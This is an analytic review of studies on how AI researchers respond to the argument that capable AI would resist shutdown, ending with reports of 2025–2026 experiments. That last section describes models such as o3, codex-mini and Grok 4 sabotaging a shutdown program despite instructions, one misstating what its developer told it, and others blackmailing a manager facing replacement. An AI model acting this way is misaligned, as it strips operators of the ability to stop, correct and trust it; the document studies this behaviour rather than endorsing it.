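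Transcripts can also show a change of mind that the speaker never reports. Nine of the 30 people who said that AGI would never happen also estimated when it would happen, apparently later in the conversation. Four said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200, and two said less than 50. This evidence doesn't depend on people's judgment of themselves, but someone who says "never" and later says "maybe in 300 years" may simply have been speaking loosely the first time.

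The same check would work for the shutdown argument. Another researcher could use the shared transcripts to find the people who gave both answers and note which one they gave last. That would come much closer to counting changed minds than any of the three questions does.

### Five months later

On July 29, 2022, Gates emailed the 86 participants in the main study. The other eleven interviewees, who had agreed beforehand to share their transcripts, didn't get the email. They included the five hand-picked experts, who had probably heard the arguments already, and the computational neuroscientist.

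Eighty-two of the 86 people replied, some after a reminder. The 95% response rate surprised Gates, and it means the missing replies can't have distorted the results much. However the other four had answered, the share reporting a lasting effect would still be between 49% and 53%.

People who said in the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect. The correlation was 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. This and the other published figures imply that almost four in five of those who said they had changed their minds reported a lasting effect, compared with about three in ten of the rest. Gates found this encouraging and suggested asking people at the end of a conversation whether they have changed their minds, because the answer "means something".

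The link between the two answers may mean less than that, because somebody who enjoyed the conversation, or who likes to please, will tend to say yes both times whether or not they changed their mind. Gates admits that the link is "a bit circular". But 70 of the 82 people told Gates that they had done nothing new at work, so politeness can't explain every answer.

Seven of the 19 people who had said no in the interview also reported a lasting effect. They may have changed their minds after thinking about it more. But a researcher could also say yes to "a lasting effect on your beliefs" without having changed any opinion, for example because they now read news about AI risk with more interest.

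### Whether accepting the argument made a difference

The study gives separate percentages for people who accepted each argument at some point in the interview. Subtracting these people from the totals gives the figures for everyone else, including a few people who never answered the question about the argument.

| Group | People | Lasting effect | New actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the shutdown argument | 46 | 25 (54%) | 5 (11%) |
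| Everyone else | 36 | 17 (47%) | 7 (19%) |
| Accepted the alignment argument | 47 | 21 (45%) | 9 (19%) |
| Everyone else | 35 | 21 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Accepted both | 30 | 14 (47%) | 5 (17%) |
| Everyone else | 52 | 28 (54%) | 7 (13%) |

People who accepted the shutdown argument reported a lasting effect slightly more often and new actions slightly less often, but neither gap is good evidence of a real difference. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a seven-point gap in lasting effects about half the time. Most of the gap in new actions would disappear if two of the seven people in the second row had answered no.

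The alignment argument shows the opposite pattern, since accepting it was associated with fewer lasting effects and more new actions. There is no obvious reason why two related arguments, which Gates presented one after the other, would affect people in opposite ways, and noise is a simpler explanation. Gates also tried to predict who would be affected and concluded that neither sympathy for the arguments nor beliefs about when AGI will arrive helped.

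These comparisons also can't show whether Gates persuaded anyone, because the 46 people in the first row include some who came to agree during the interview and some who would have agreed before it started.

The correlation between accepting the shutdown argument and reporting a change of mind in the interview is better evidence. It was only 0.10, and for the alignment argument it was 0.01. If Gates had persuaded many people of the shutdown argument, and they had noticed, those who accepted it should have reported changing their minds considerably more often than those who rejected it. People who already accepted the argument before the interview would weaken the correlation, so this evidence isn't decisive. But it suggests that many of the 24 people who reported changing their minds were referring to something other than the shutdown argument.

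Expecting AGI may help explain who changed their minds. People who expected it were somewhat more likely to report a change of mind (correlation 0.24, p = 0.07), and people who were sure it would never happen hardly ever did. This fits the earlier finding that few people who don't expect AGI to be built worry about its risks.

### Who did something new at work

Thirteen people told Gates in the interview that they might be interested in working on alignment. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. The three people who already worked on alignment did not report any either.

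Of the 28 people who had said they wouldn't work on alignment and who replied in July, seven reported changing their minds. The other five reports came from people with no answer about alignment work. If the interested and uninterested groups were equally likely to report a change, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 13, so the result is curious but not conclusive.

Gates suspects that researchers understood the question about alignment work to be about whether they were free to take on a project and whether it would fit their current work. Someone could say no to that and still do something smaller, such as getting a colleague involved. The comments people sent with their replies mentioned projects and decisions at work.

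Some of the people who reported new actions had said that AGI would never happen, and almost none of them had heard of AI alignment. A vision researcher who started testing a classifier more thoroughly because of the interview could truthfully report a new action, even though it had nothing to do with whether a machine resists being switched off.

### What a yes leaves out

A yes doesn't show which way a researcher's views changed. For example, someone who had vaguely assumed that a clever machine would resist being shut down might hear the memo story, decide that any competent company would audit the memos, and answer yes because they now worry less. The 21 people who never accepted the alignment argument but reported a lasting effect may have warmed to it later, found better reasons to reject it, or, as the team that analyzed the interviews supposed, simply found the discussion interesting.

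A yes also doesn't show how much a researcher's view changed. Scientists looking back on research they did jointly with their opponents often struggle to say plainly whether anyone's beliefs shifted. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. One of them wrote that "each theory has evolved a bit". Gates's email offered only yes and no, so people with that sort of answer had to choose one or the other.

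Asking people how much their opinion has changed is generally a poor way to find out. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) studied survey questions such as "does this make you more or less supportive?" and found that people often report how supportive they are instead of how much they have changed. A voter who would never have voted for a politician will say that a scandal made them less likely to. Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what they would think if they had never learned the information. According to *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the usual format gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than this alternative does.

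Gates didn't ask about direction, so this error can't have occurred. There is also little sign that researchers reported whether they agreed with the arguments instead of whether they had changed their minds, since agreement and reported change were almost unrelated. They could still have answered a different question, such as whether they had liked the interview, and the wording of the first question almost encouraged this.

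By July the researchers also had to remember what they had believed in February. New AI models had come out in between, and someone who had become more impressed by AI because of them might have credited the interview instead. To separate the two effects, Gates would have needed to ask similar researchers who had not been interviewed how their views had changed over the same months.

Even without such a group, asking the same question before and after would have shown the direction and size of any change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that did this at a Harvard talk on extinction from AI, with matched answers from 89 people. Doing the same in Gates's interviews would have been awkward, because asking about shutdown at the start would have revealed the subject.

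### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, recorded opinions before and after a much longer discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the discussion an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

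They then spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31 hours, compared with less than an hour for Gates's interviewees.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Individual changes |
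|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 5 up, 4 down |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0 up, 6 down |

Fifteen of the 22 people (68%) changed their forecasts, not counting one skeptic who only corrected a typo. If we looked only at whether people changed their forecasts, this project might have looked more persuasive than Gates's interviews. But the gap between the two groups' medians shrank by only a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and nearly all of that change came from the concerned group. The skeptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points, while their mean fell.

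Some forecasts changed for reasons that had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned people who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how politicians and the public had responded to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to take the subject seriously. Another said they now better understood how often species had died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

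In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding didn't cause their disagreement. The skeptics listed Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which includes the shutdown argument, among the other side's reasons for concern, but knowing the argument had little effect on their forecasts.

Gates's researchers may have been easier to persuade. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, whereas most of Gates's interviewees hadn't thought much about the subject and had less of a position to defend. The forecasts were also about a much larger claim. A skeptic could come to accept that a coffee robot has a reason to protect its off switch and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, because many other things would have to go wrong first.

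Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's project summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, disagreed about what the skeptics' resistance meant. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, which always takes more arguing. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is an extremely strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. This is a serious objection to a detailed story of human extinction, but it is weaker against the shutdown argument, which is much shorter and which the forecasters weren't judging on its own.

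The skeptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. One of the most informative questions the two groups found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 points.

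Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of later reaching 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average. A skeptic who would change their mind completely if an AI avoided shutdown could still expect to change it very little.

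Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the two sides can interpret a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" differently. If told the answer is yes, a concerned person may picture a machine defying powerful governments, while a skeptic expects a harmless case that only technically counts as resistance.

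## Later conversations and surveys, 2022 to 2026

AI researchers answered questions about related claims in several later studies, some of which had far more participants than Gates's. In one survey, about half of the experts agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. In another, researchers named what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% mentioned existential risk. These results are compatible because the experts in the first survey judged a claim they were given, while the researchers in the second had to think of a worry themselves.

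### How academics received the arguments

Marius Hobbhahn talked to academics about AI safety for several years while he was a student in Tübingen. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) estimated that he had 100 to 200 conversations, including short chats beside a poster, group meetings and invited talks. Most were with PhD students. He had no fixed questions and published no counts, so his account describes the reactions he often heard but can't show how common they were.

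One of these was a strong intuition that "AI is just a tool and will just do what we want", which combines two replies to the shutdown argument. The first, that AI is just a tool, denies the argument's first premise, because a tool has no goals. The second, that AI will do what we want, gives the machine a goal, and the coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch because it is trying to do what somebody asked.

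Most of the academics found deliberate harm, such as a government using AI for surveillance, easier to imagine. The idea that a powerful system might do damage nobody intended was new to many of them and sounded far-fetched. Hobbhahn says it usually seemed less far-fetched to them after some discussion, but he was arguing for the idea, as Gates was, and some of them may just have been polite.

People took Hobbhahn less seriously when he began with human extinction, and they were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what goes on inside a neural network. One technical point he recommends, which is close to Gates's memo story, is that a system powerful enough to understand that people are training it has an incentive to deceive them. A commenter pointed out that his poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes". Hobbhahn answered that many of his conversations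 did get to extinction, but only after half an hour or so on other things.

Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, and suggested that this was because their standing depended on their current research or because they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. If anything, Gates's results point the other way, since age made little difference and researchers with more citations tended to be more sympathetic. Neither study is strong evidence about senior researchers, because Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors and Gates interviewed three full professors.

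Even the academics who agreed the problem was serious rarely did anything about it. Many asked how they could contribute, but they were often more interested in making their existing research sound like safety work than in changing it.

In a 2022 pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns tested more systematically how researchers respond to written arguments. They gave the same eight texts and talks to about 28 randomly selected authors from three machine learning conferences, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

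Two of the eight are especially relevant to shutdown. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) contains his sentence about a capable system preferring to go on existing, and in the other, a talk, Carlsmith argues that AI might seek power. The researchers agreed with Russell's text about as much as with Gates's own talk on the interviews, and agreed more only with a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. However, they found Russell's text less informative, and it came fifth overall, while Carlsmith's talk came last.

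Each rating covers a whole text, and the texts differ in length, subject and author, so the ratings don't show that researchers accept the shutdown argument when Russell makes it and reject it when Carlsmith does. Readers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fears, and wanted empirical evidence and more from AI researchers. One commenter noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, which may make them easier to agree with. Another suggested swapping the authors' names to test how much the ratings depended on the author's standing in the field. Gates and Burns didn't ask readers whether any of the texts had changed their minds.

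Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 skeptical members of the effective altruism movement, who probably knew the arguments better. He focused on collecting and organizing their objections. Because he chose them for their doubts, the interviews can't show how many well-informed people reject the shutdown argument.

### Disagreement among safety experts

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reported that seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. It is unclear whether the other eight believed it, since not every subject came up in every interview.

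McLean looked for people with a range of opinions, but everyone he approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, and its researchers are among the most pessimistic. The sample therefore leaves out outright skeptics and some of the argument's firmest supporters.

The shutdown argument is one step in the takeover story. In that story, somebody builds a very capable system whose goals don't quite match those of its operators. The system may pretend to share their goals so that they won't modify it, and it eventually seizes control because control would help it achieve its own goals.

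Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, thought its assumptions no longer fitted the way AI was developing. People can ask a language model for a short script in a few words and usually get what they had in mind without listing many conditions. He expected that if AI did take over, a person would have told it to.

This is good evidence against the fear that an AI system will follow the words of an instruction and ignore its obvious meaning. It is weaker evidence against the shutdown argument, because a system that understands exactly what its owner means by "run this company for ten years" still can't do it once somebody switches it off. Two of the experts made a more relevant point, that a language model on its own isn't very frightening because it has no long-term goals.

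Adam Gleave, one of the four optimists of 2019, sounded less confident than before that people would defeat a hostile system. He said that an AI no more capable than himself could pose a serious risk if it were cheap to run and could copy itself, and he suggested imagining what a thousand copies of oneself could do if they worked constantly. Copying complicates the shutdown argument, because a system with a thousand copies loses little when people switch one off but is much harder to switch off altogether.

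When McLean asked safety experts about their community's mistakes, one of the most common themes was that it relied too much on theoretical argument. The machine learning researchers in the pilot study had made much the same complaint. Safety experts can evidently dislike long chains of reasoning, as the skeptics do, and still think the risk is real.

More recent interviews bear on the reply that people would keep watch. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. If they are right, outside testers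 and ordinary users will be less likely to notice when such a system resists correction. Oversight would then depend mostly on the developers' own staff, who may be under pressure to keep the research going.

### Half of the experts expected a drive for self-preservation

Severin Field, who also led the study of automated research, had earlier turned Gates's interviews into a questionnaire for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field used the language model Claude to extract objections and counterarguments from 42 of the interviews, then reworded the top nine as statements. Experts rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the nine are relevant here.

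| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
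| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. The safety researchers came mainly from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7 rounded, for example), so only seven of them seem to have rated the statements.

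With so few people, chance could easily explain why safety researchers were slightly more likely than academics to expect a drive for self-preservation. The two groups disagreed far more about whether people could stop an advanced AI, with average answers on the off switch differing by 1.64 points. If there were seven safety researchers, their average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed that people can always turn an AI off. Gates had asked about the incentive and the danger in a single question, so the 2022 counts can't be used to separate views on the two.

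The 51% falls between Gates's figures of 60% for people who agreed at any point and at most 44% for people who agreed throughout. With samples this small, the 51% is not evidence that opinion changed after 2022.

Field's statement also differs somewhat from the shutdown argument. A researcher who accepts the coffee example might disagree with the statement because the robot has no spontaneous drive to stay on. Another might agree with it for a reason unrelated to the coffee example, such as that language models learn from human writing and could pick up a fear of death. The statement covers both control and self-preservation, so an expert who expects only one of them has no good answer to choose.

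Most of the experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea. The abstract of Field's paper gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Among academics, the last figure was 70%.

The idea is less obscure than these numbers make it look. Some standard machine learning terms were only moderately better known. For example, 41% of the experts were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% didn't know the term but agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge.

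Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research may explain more of the skepticism than real disagreement does. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the people who know such terms presumably include the safety researchers, none of whom thought we can always turn AIs off, so part of the gap may come from them alone. Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were also less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the rest). Only about 23 people knew that term, though, and a gap of that size could well be due to chance.

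Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that reading about the idea persuades people, because, as in Gates's study, those who already find it plausible have more reason to read about it.

### Tools and agents

Field found two clusters of answers. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", experts who thought future AIs would have no goals also tended to think that people can always turn them off and that others exaggerate the risks. They wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", experts who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

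The first cluster contains two separate replies to the shutdown argument. One is that an AI has no goals and therefore no reason to resist, and the other is that people can always reach the off switch. If either is true, the other matters much less. Someone can hold both views in case one is wrong, but the fact that they go together suggests that many experts start from a general picture of AI and accept whatever objections fit it. Answering one objection may then leave that picture unchanged, which could be why some of Gates's interviewees moved on to a new objection instead of changing their minds.

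The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field included links between beliefs with a correlation as low as 0.25, which means one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of the experts also agreed with statements from both sides, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Holding both views is reasonable, since a researcher may think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want colleagues to work on it.

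The survey also had a comparison group, which Gates's interviews lacked. Field had the experts rate the statements before and after a short reading, which a computer assigned at random. Some read an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, and others read Bill Joy's warning about new technologies or Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The comparison group read a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

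The experts rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it hardly changed their answers. Answers trended slightly towards more concern, but Field couldn't establish that any of the readings had caused this. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The survey is also a much weaker test than Gates's interviews, because participants couldn't raise objections and hear replies.

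### Russell's passage in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, which interviewed the four optimists in 2019, also surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) quotes a passage from Russell that makes three claims.

1. The goal people give a machine may not match human values, which nobody can define exactly.
2. A capable enough machine will want "its own continued existence" and more resources, because both help with its task.
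3. A system that optimizes only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes.

The coffee robot is the clearest example of the third claim. If its score depends only on how soon the coffee arrives, it will drive down the corridor as fast as it can and knock over the vase by the door to save a tenth of a second.

After reading the passage, respondents answer the question, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" They can choose from two forms of no, that the problem isn't real or that it isn't important, and three forms of yes, ranging from "moderately important" to "among the most important problems in the field".

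A respondent can answer yes to this question without accepting the shutdown argument, because someone can think that mismatched goals are a very important problem and still doubt that machines will care about their own existence. Gates asked about alignment and shutdown separately, and many researchers accepted only one of the two arguments. A no is just as hard to interpret, since a researcher might agree with Russell's reasoning but expect engineers to deal with the problem easily.

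In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, 70% of the researchers agreed with Russell's broad argument. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 41% called the problem "very important" in 2023. The later figure leaves out everyone who chose a stronger or weaker yes, so the two figures don't show that agreement fell.

The post's author thought it "crazy" not to rank the problem among the most important in the field. A commenter replied that a problem is important only when there is a reasonable way to attack it. By that standard, a researcher could expect machines to resist being shut down but call the problem unimportant because they see no promising way to prevent it. AI Impacts asked separately how hard the problem is, but researchers who think like the commenter would already have taken difficulty into account when judging its importance.

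AI Impacts took some of the same precautions as Gates. According to its *FAQ*, the group obscured the survey's topic in the invitation, paid people to take part and asked test respondents to think aloud so that it could find confusing questions. It also found that seemingly unimportant differences in wording affected the answers, so it has kept several versions of some questions.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the 2023 survey for leaving out conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who attend those conferences may well give present harms more weight than machines that resist their operators. The same objection applies to Gates's 2022 interviews, because the interviewees came from NeurIPS and ICML.

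### What researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers an open question, to avoid suggesting answers: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they objected that AI Impacts treats researchers as experts who can predict the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other concerns.

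The survey team invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers. The team then revised them and sorted all the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to at most three.

| Worry | Share of answers |
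|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| AI as a "black box" | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Lack of human oversight | 1.9% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, called the results "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk". She did most of the sorting and read thousands of the answers over a summer. She noted that a larger group worried about the control of advanced AI. The 3% figure was about the same in universities and companies, which suggested to her that the language of existential risk had spread beyond Silicon Valley.

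The exact figure depends on how the team categorized the answers. A researcher worried about a machine that nobody can switch off might have written "rogue AI", "loss of control" or "superintelligence", and the team could have put these answers in three different categories. Together, existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment account for at most 10.4% of answers, and somewhat less if some answers are in more than one category. That is about the same share as malicious use alone. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so under any grouping, researchers mentioned people using AI badly far more often than AI escaping human control.

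This agrees with the conversations. In Gates's interviews, the most common of the three additional replies was that misuse is a bigger problem, and the academics in Tübingen also found deliberate harm more plausible. One respondent in London's survey wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and then described how people use much less intelligent systems for their own benefit.

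Some other answers resemble replies to the shutdown argument. One respondent denied that the machine has a goal, answering "Nothing, it's just a software". Others feared that oversight would fail. One worried that people would hand over important decisions "with little human involvement". Lack of oversight, uncritical use and black boxes together account for up to 8.7% of the answers. In 2022, many researchers told Gates that humans would keep watch over AI systems. The London answers show that some researchers doubt this even when nobody has mentioned shutdown.

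Researchers who expected AGI answered differently from those who didn't, as in Gates's interviews. About half of the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. Only 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%).

### Why prompted and unprompted answers differ

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. This is a prompted question, because it names the danger for everyone who answers.

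The 5% is a probability, so it can't be compared with the 3.4% of London's respondents who named existential risk, which is a share of people. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious harm from misuse at 60%. Asked for their greatest worry, all 100 might name misuse, so the share naming extinction would be 0%. If they all considered extinction so much worse that even a 5% chance outweighed everything else, the share would be 100%, even though their probability estimates were the same.

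An open question therefore shows what is on researchers' minds and what they consider most pressing, but not what they would reject. A researcher who has never thought about shutdown won't mention it, and neither will one who accepts the argument but expects the problem to arise in 80 years. Questions that name the danger, by contrast, get an opinion from everyone, including people who had none until they read the question and may give a different one a week later.

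The order of the questions can matter too. In the 2022 questionnaire, the questions about extinction come after Russell's passage, so anyone who received both had just read a short case for taking the danger seriously. Answers to the extinction question can also vary widely depending on who is asked. At the Harvard talk described earlier, the audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and the estimates were two years apart, but people who go to a talk on extinction are also more likely to fear it.

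| Study | What researchers had to do | Result | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2022 | Respond to the shutdown argument in conversation | 60% agreed at some point | Whether they accept the argument once someone has explained and defended it |
| Field | Rate a statement about self-preservation drives | 51% agreed | Whether they expect such drives, for whatever reason |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Rate the importance of the problem Russell describes | 41% said "very important" | How much priority they give to misaligned goals and self-preservation together |
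| AI Impacts, 2023 | Estimate the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5% | How likely they think disaster is, from any kind of AI advance |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Name their greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk | What concerns them most without a prompt |

Field's statement is the closest match to Gates's question, and the two results are similar even though one came from a questionnaire and the other from long conversations. Researchers could give the same answers to the other three questions whether all of them accepted the shutdown argument or hardly any did. For example, a researcher might think that any capable machine would try to stay on, but that engineers will probably prevent it and that fake videos are what to worry about this year.

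## Shutdown tests since 2025 and the researchers' objections

In 2022, some researchers told Gates that they would need to see examples in current systems before working on alignment. Shermohammed and Gates reported in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (2023) that many also assumed someone else, such as the leading AI companies or the government, had safety under control.

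Since 2025, several groups have published tests in which AI models disabled a shutdown program or blackmailed a manager who was about to replace them. In July 2026, AI agents also broke into a real company's computers during a test. Researchers who wanted examples now have some, but people disagree about how to interpret them.

### Math problems with a shutdown in the middle

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies whether people can keep control of AI, gave models a task much like fetching coffee. Each model had to solve some simple math problems on a computer that it operated by typing commands (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*). Partway through, the model saw a notice that the computer would shut down. The model could accept this and leave the problems unfinished, or disable the shutdown and carry on.

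o3, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Nobody had asked it to stay on. But the notice told it about the shutdown, and the shutdown program was within its reach, so the experiment supplied two premises that the coffee argument has to assume. It can't show that a model would discover a threat to its task without help.

Resistance to shutdown also varied widely between models. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted. When the team added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs.

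Critics pointed out that the team had given the models two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown. The team then tried four firmer wordings of the shutdown instruction. Clearer instructions generally reduced sabotage, but one OpenAI model, codex-mini, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when told to comply even if it hadn't finished. Sabotage became more common when the team moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize, and the team couldn't explain why.

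A later version of the experiment covered thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

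These figures give some support to the 2022 objection that nobody would design a system to resist. The instruction works like a penalty in a loss function for touching the switch, because it gives the model something besides the task to take into account. One sentence was enough for most models. Grok 4 needed a very firm one, and a 2% resistance rate is still high for a system that people have to stop often. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries to shut it down 50 times has a 64% chance of meeting resistance at least once.

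The tests are less informative about whether people would notice resistance in time, because Palisade's researchers were looking for it and could read every command. When asked afterwards what they had done, the models often reported the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. But one said the developer had told it to override the shutdown, when the developer had told it the opposite, so asking a system what it did is not a reliable form of oversight. Schlatter and his colleagues nevertheless thought that the models of July 2025 posed no significant threat, because they couldn't yet create and carry out long-term plans.

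In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that a language model controlling a physical robot had resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

### Google DeepMind's explanation

Rohin Shah, one of the four optimists of 2019, suggested that his colleagues at Google DeepMind investigate Palisade's result. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times with each of several wordings. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if its next action led to the shutdown.

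| What Gemini 2.5 Pro learned about the shutdown | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Only that the next step would trigger it | 7% |
| In advance, that it might happen and that the model must comply | 84% |
| That complying mattered more than any other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| Nothing until it had finished the math problems | 100% |

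Gemini's 7% is low partly because the model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. The strict rule counts both as failures, though neither is sabotage. With the warning in the second row, however, some of the remaining failures were attempts to disable the shutdown program.

Gemini's written reasoning may explain its failures to comply. In every failure after the warning, the reasoning cited a need to finish the main task or at least keep its progress. It also often raised the possibility that the notice was part of a puzzle. In 89% of the failures in the second row, it included the question of whether getting past the shutdown was the real challenge.

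A reader of the post objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous. Someone told to take a quiz and to let anyone who comes in take their pen, the reader argued, wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers answered that the test was more like an escape room, where a voice announces that taking the next key will end the game. A player might reasonably suspect that the voice is part of the game. This is a plausible explanation of what Gemini did, because the math problems were very easy and the notice was dramatic. It would also worry an operator, because a system that mistook a real shutdown for a puzzle would keep running.

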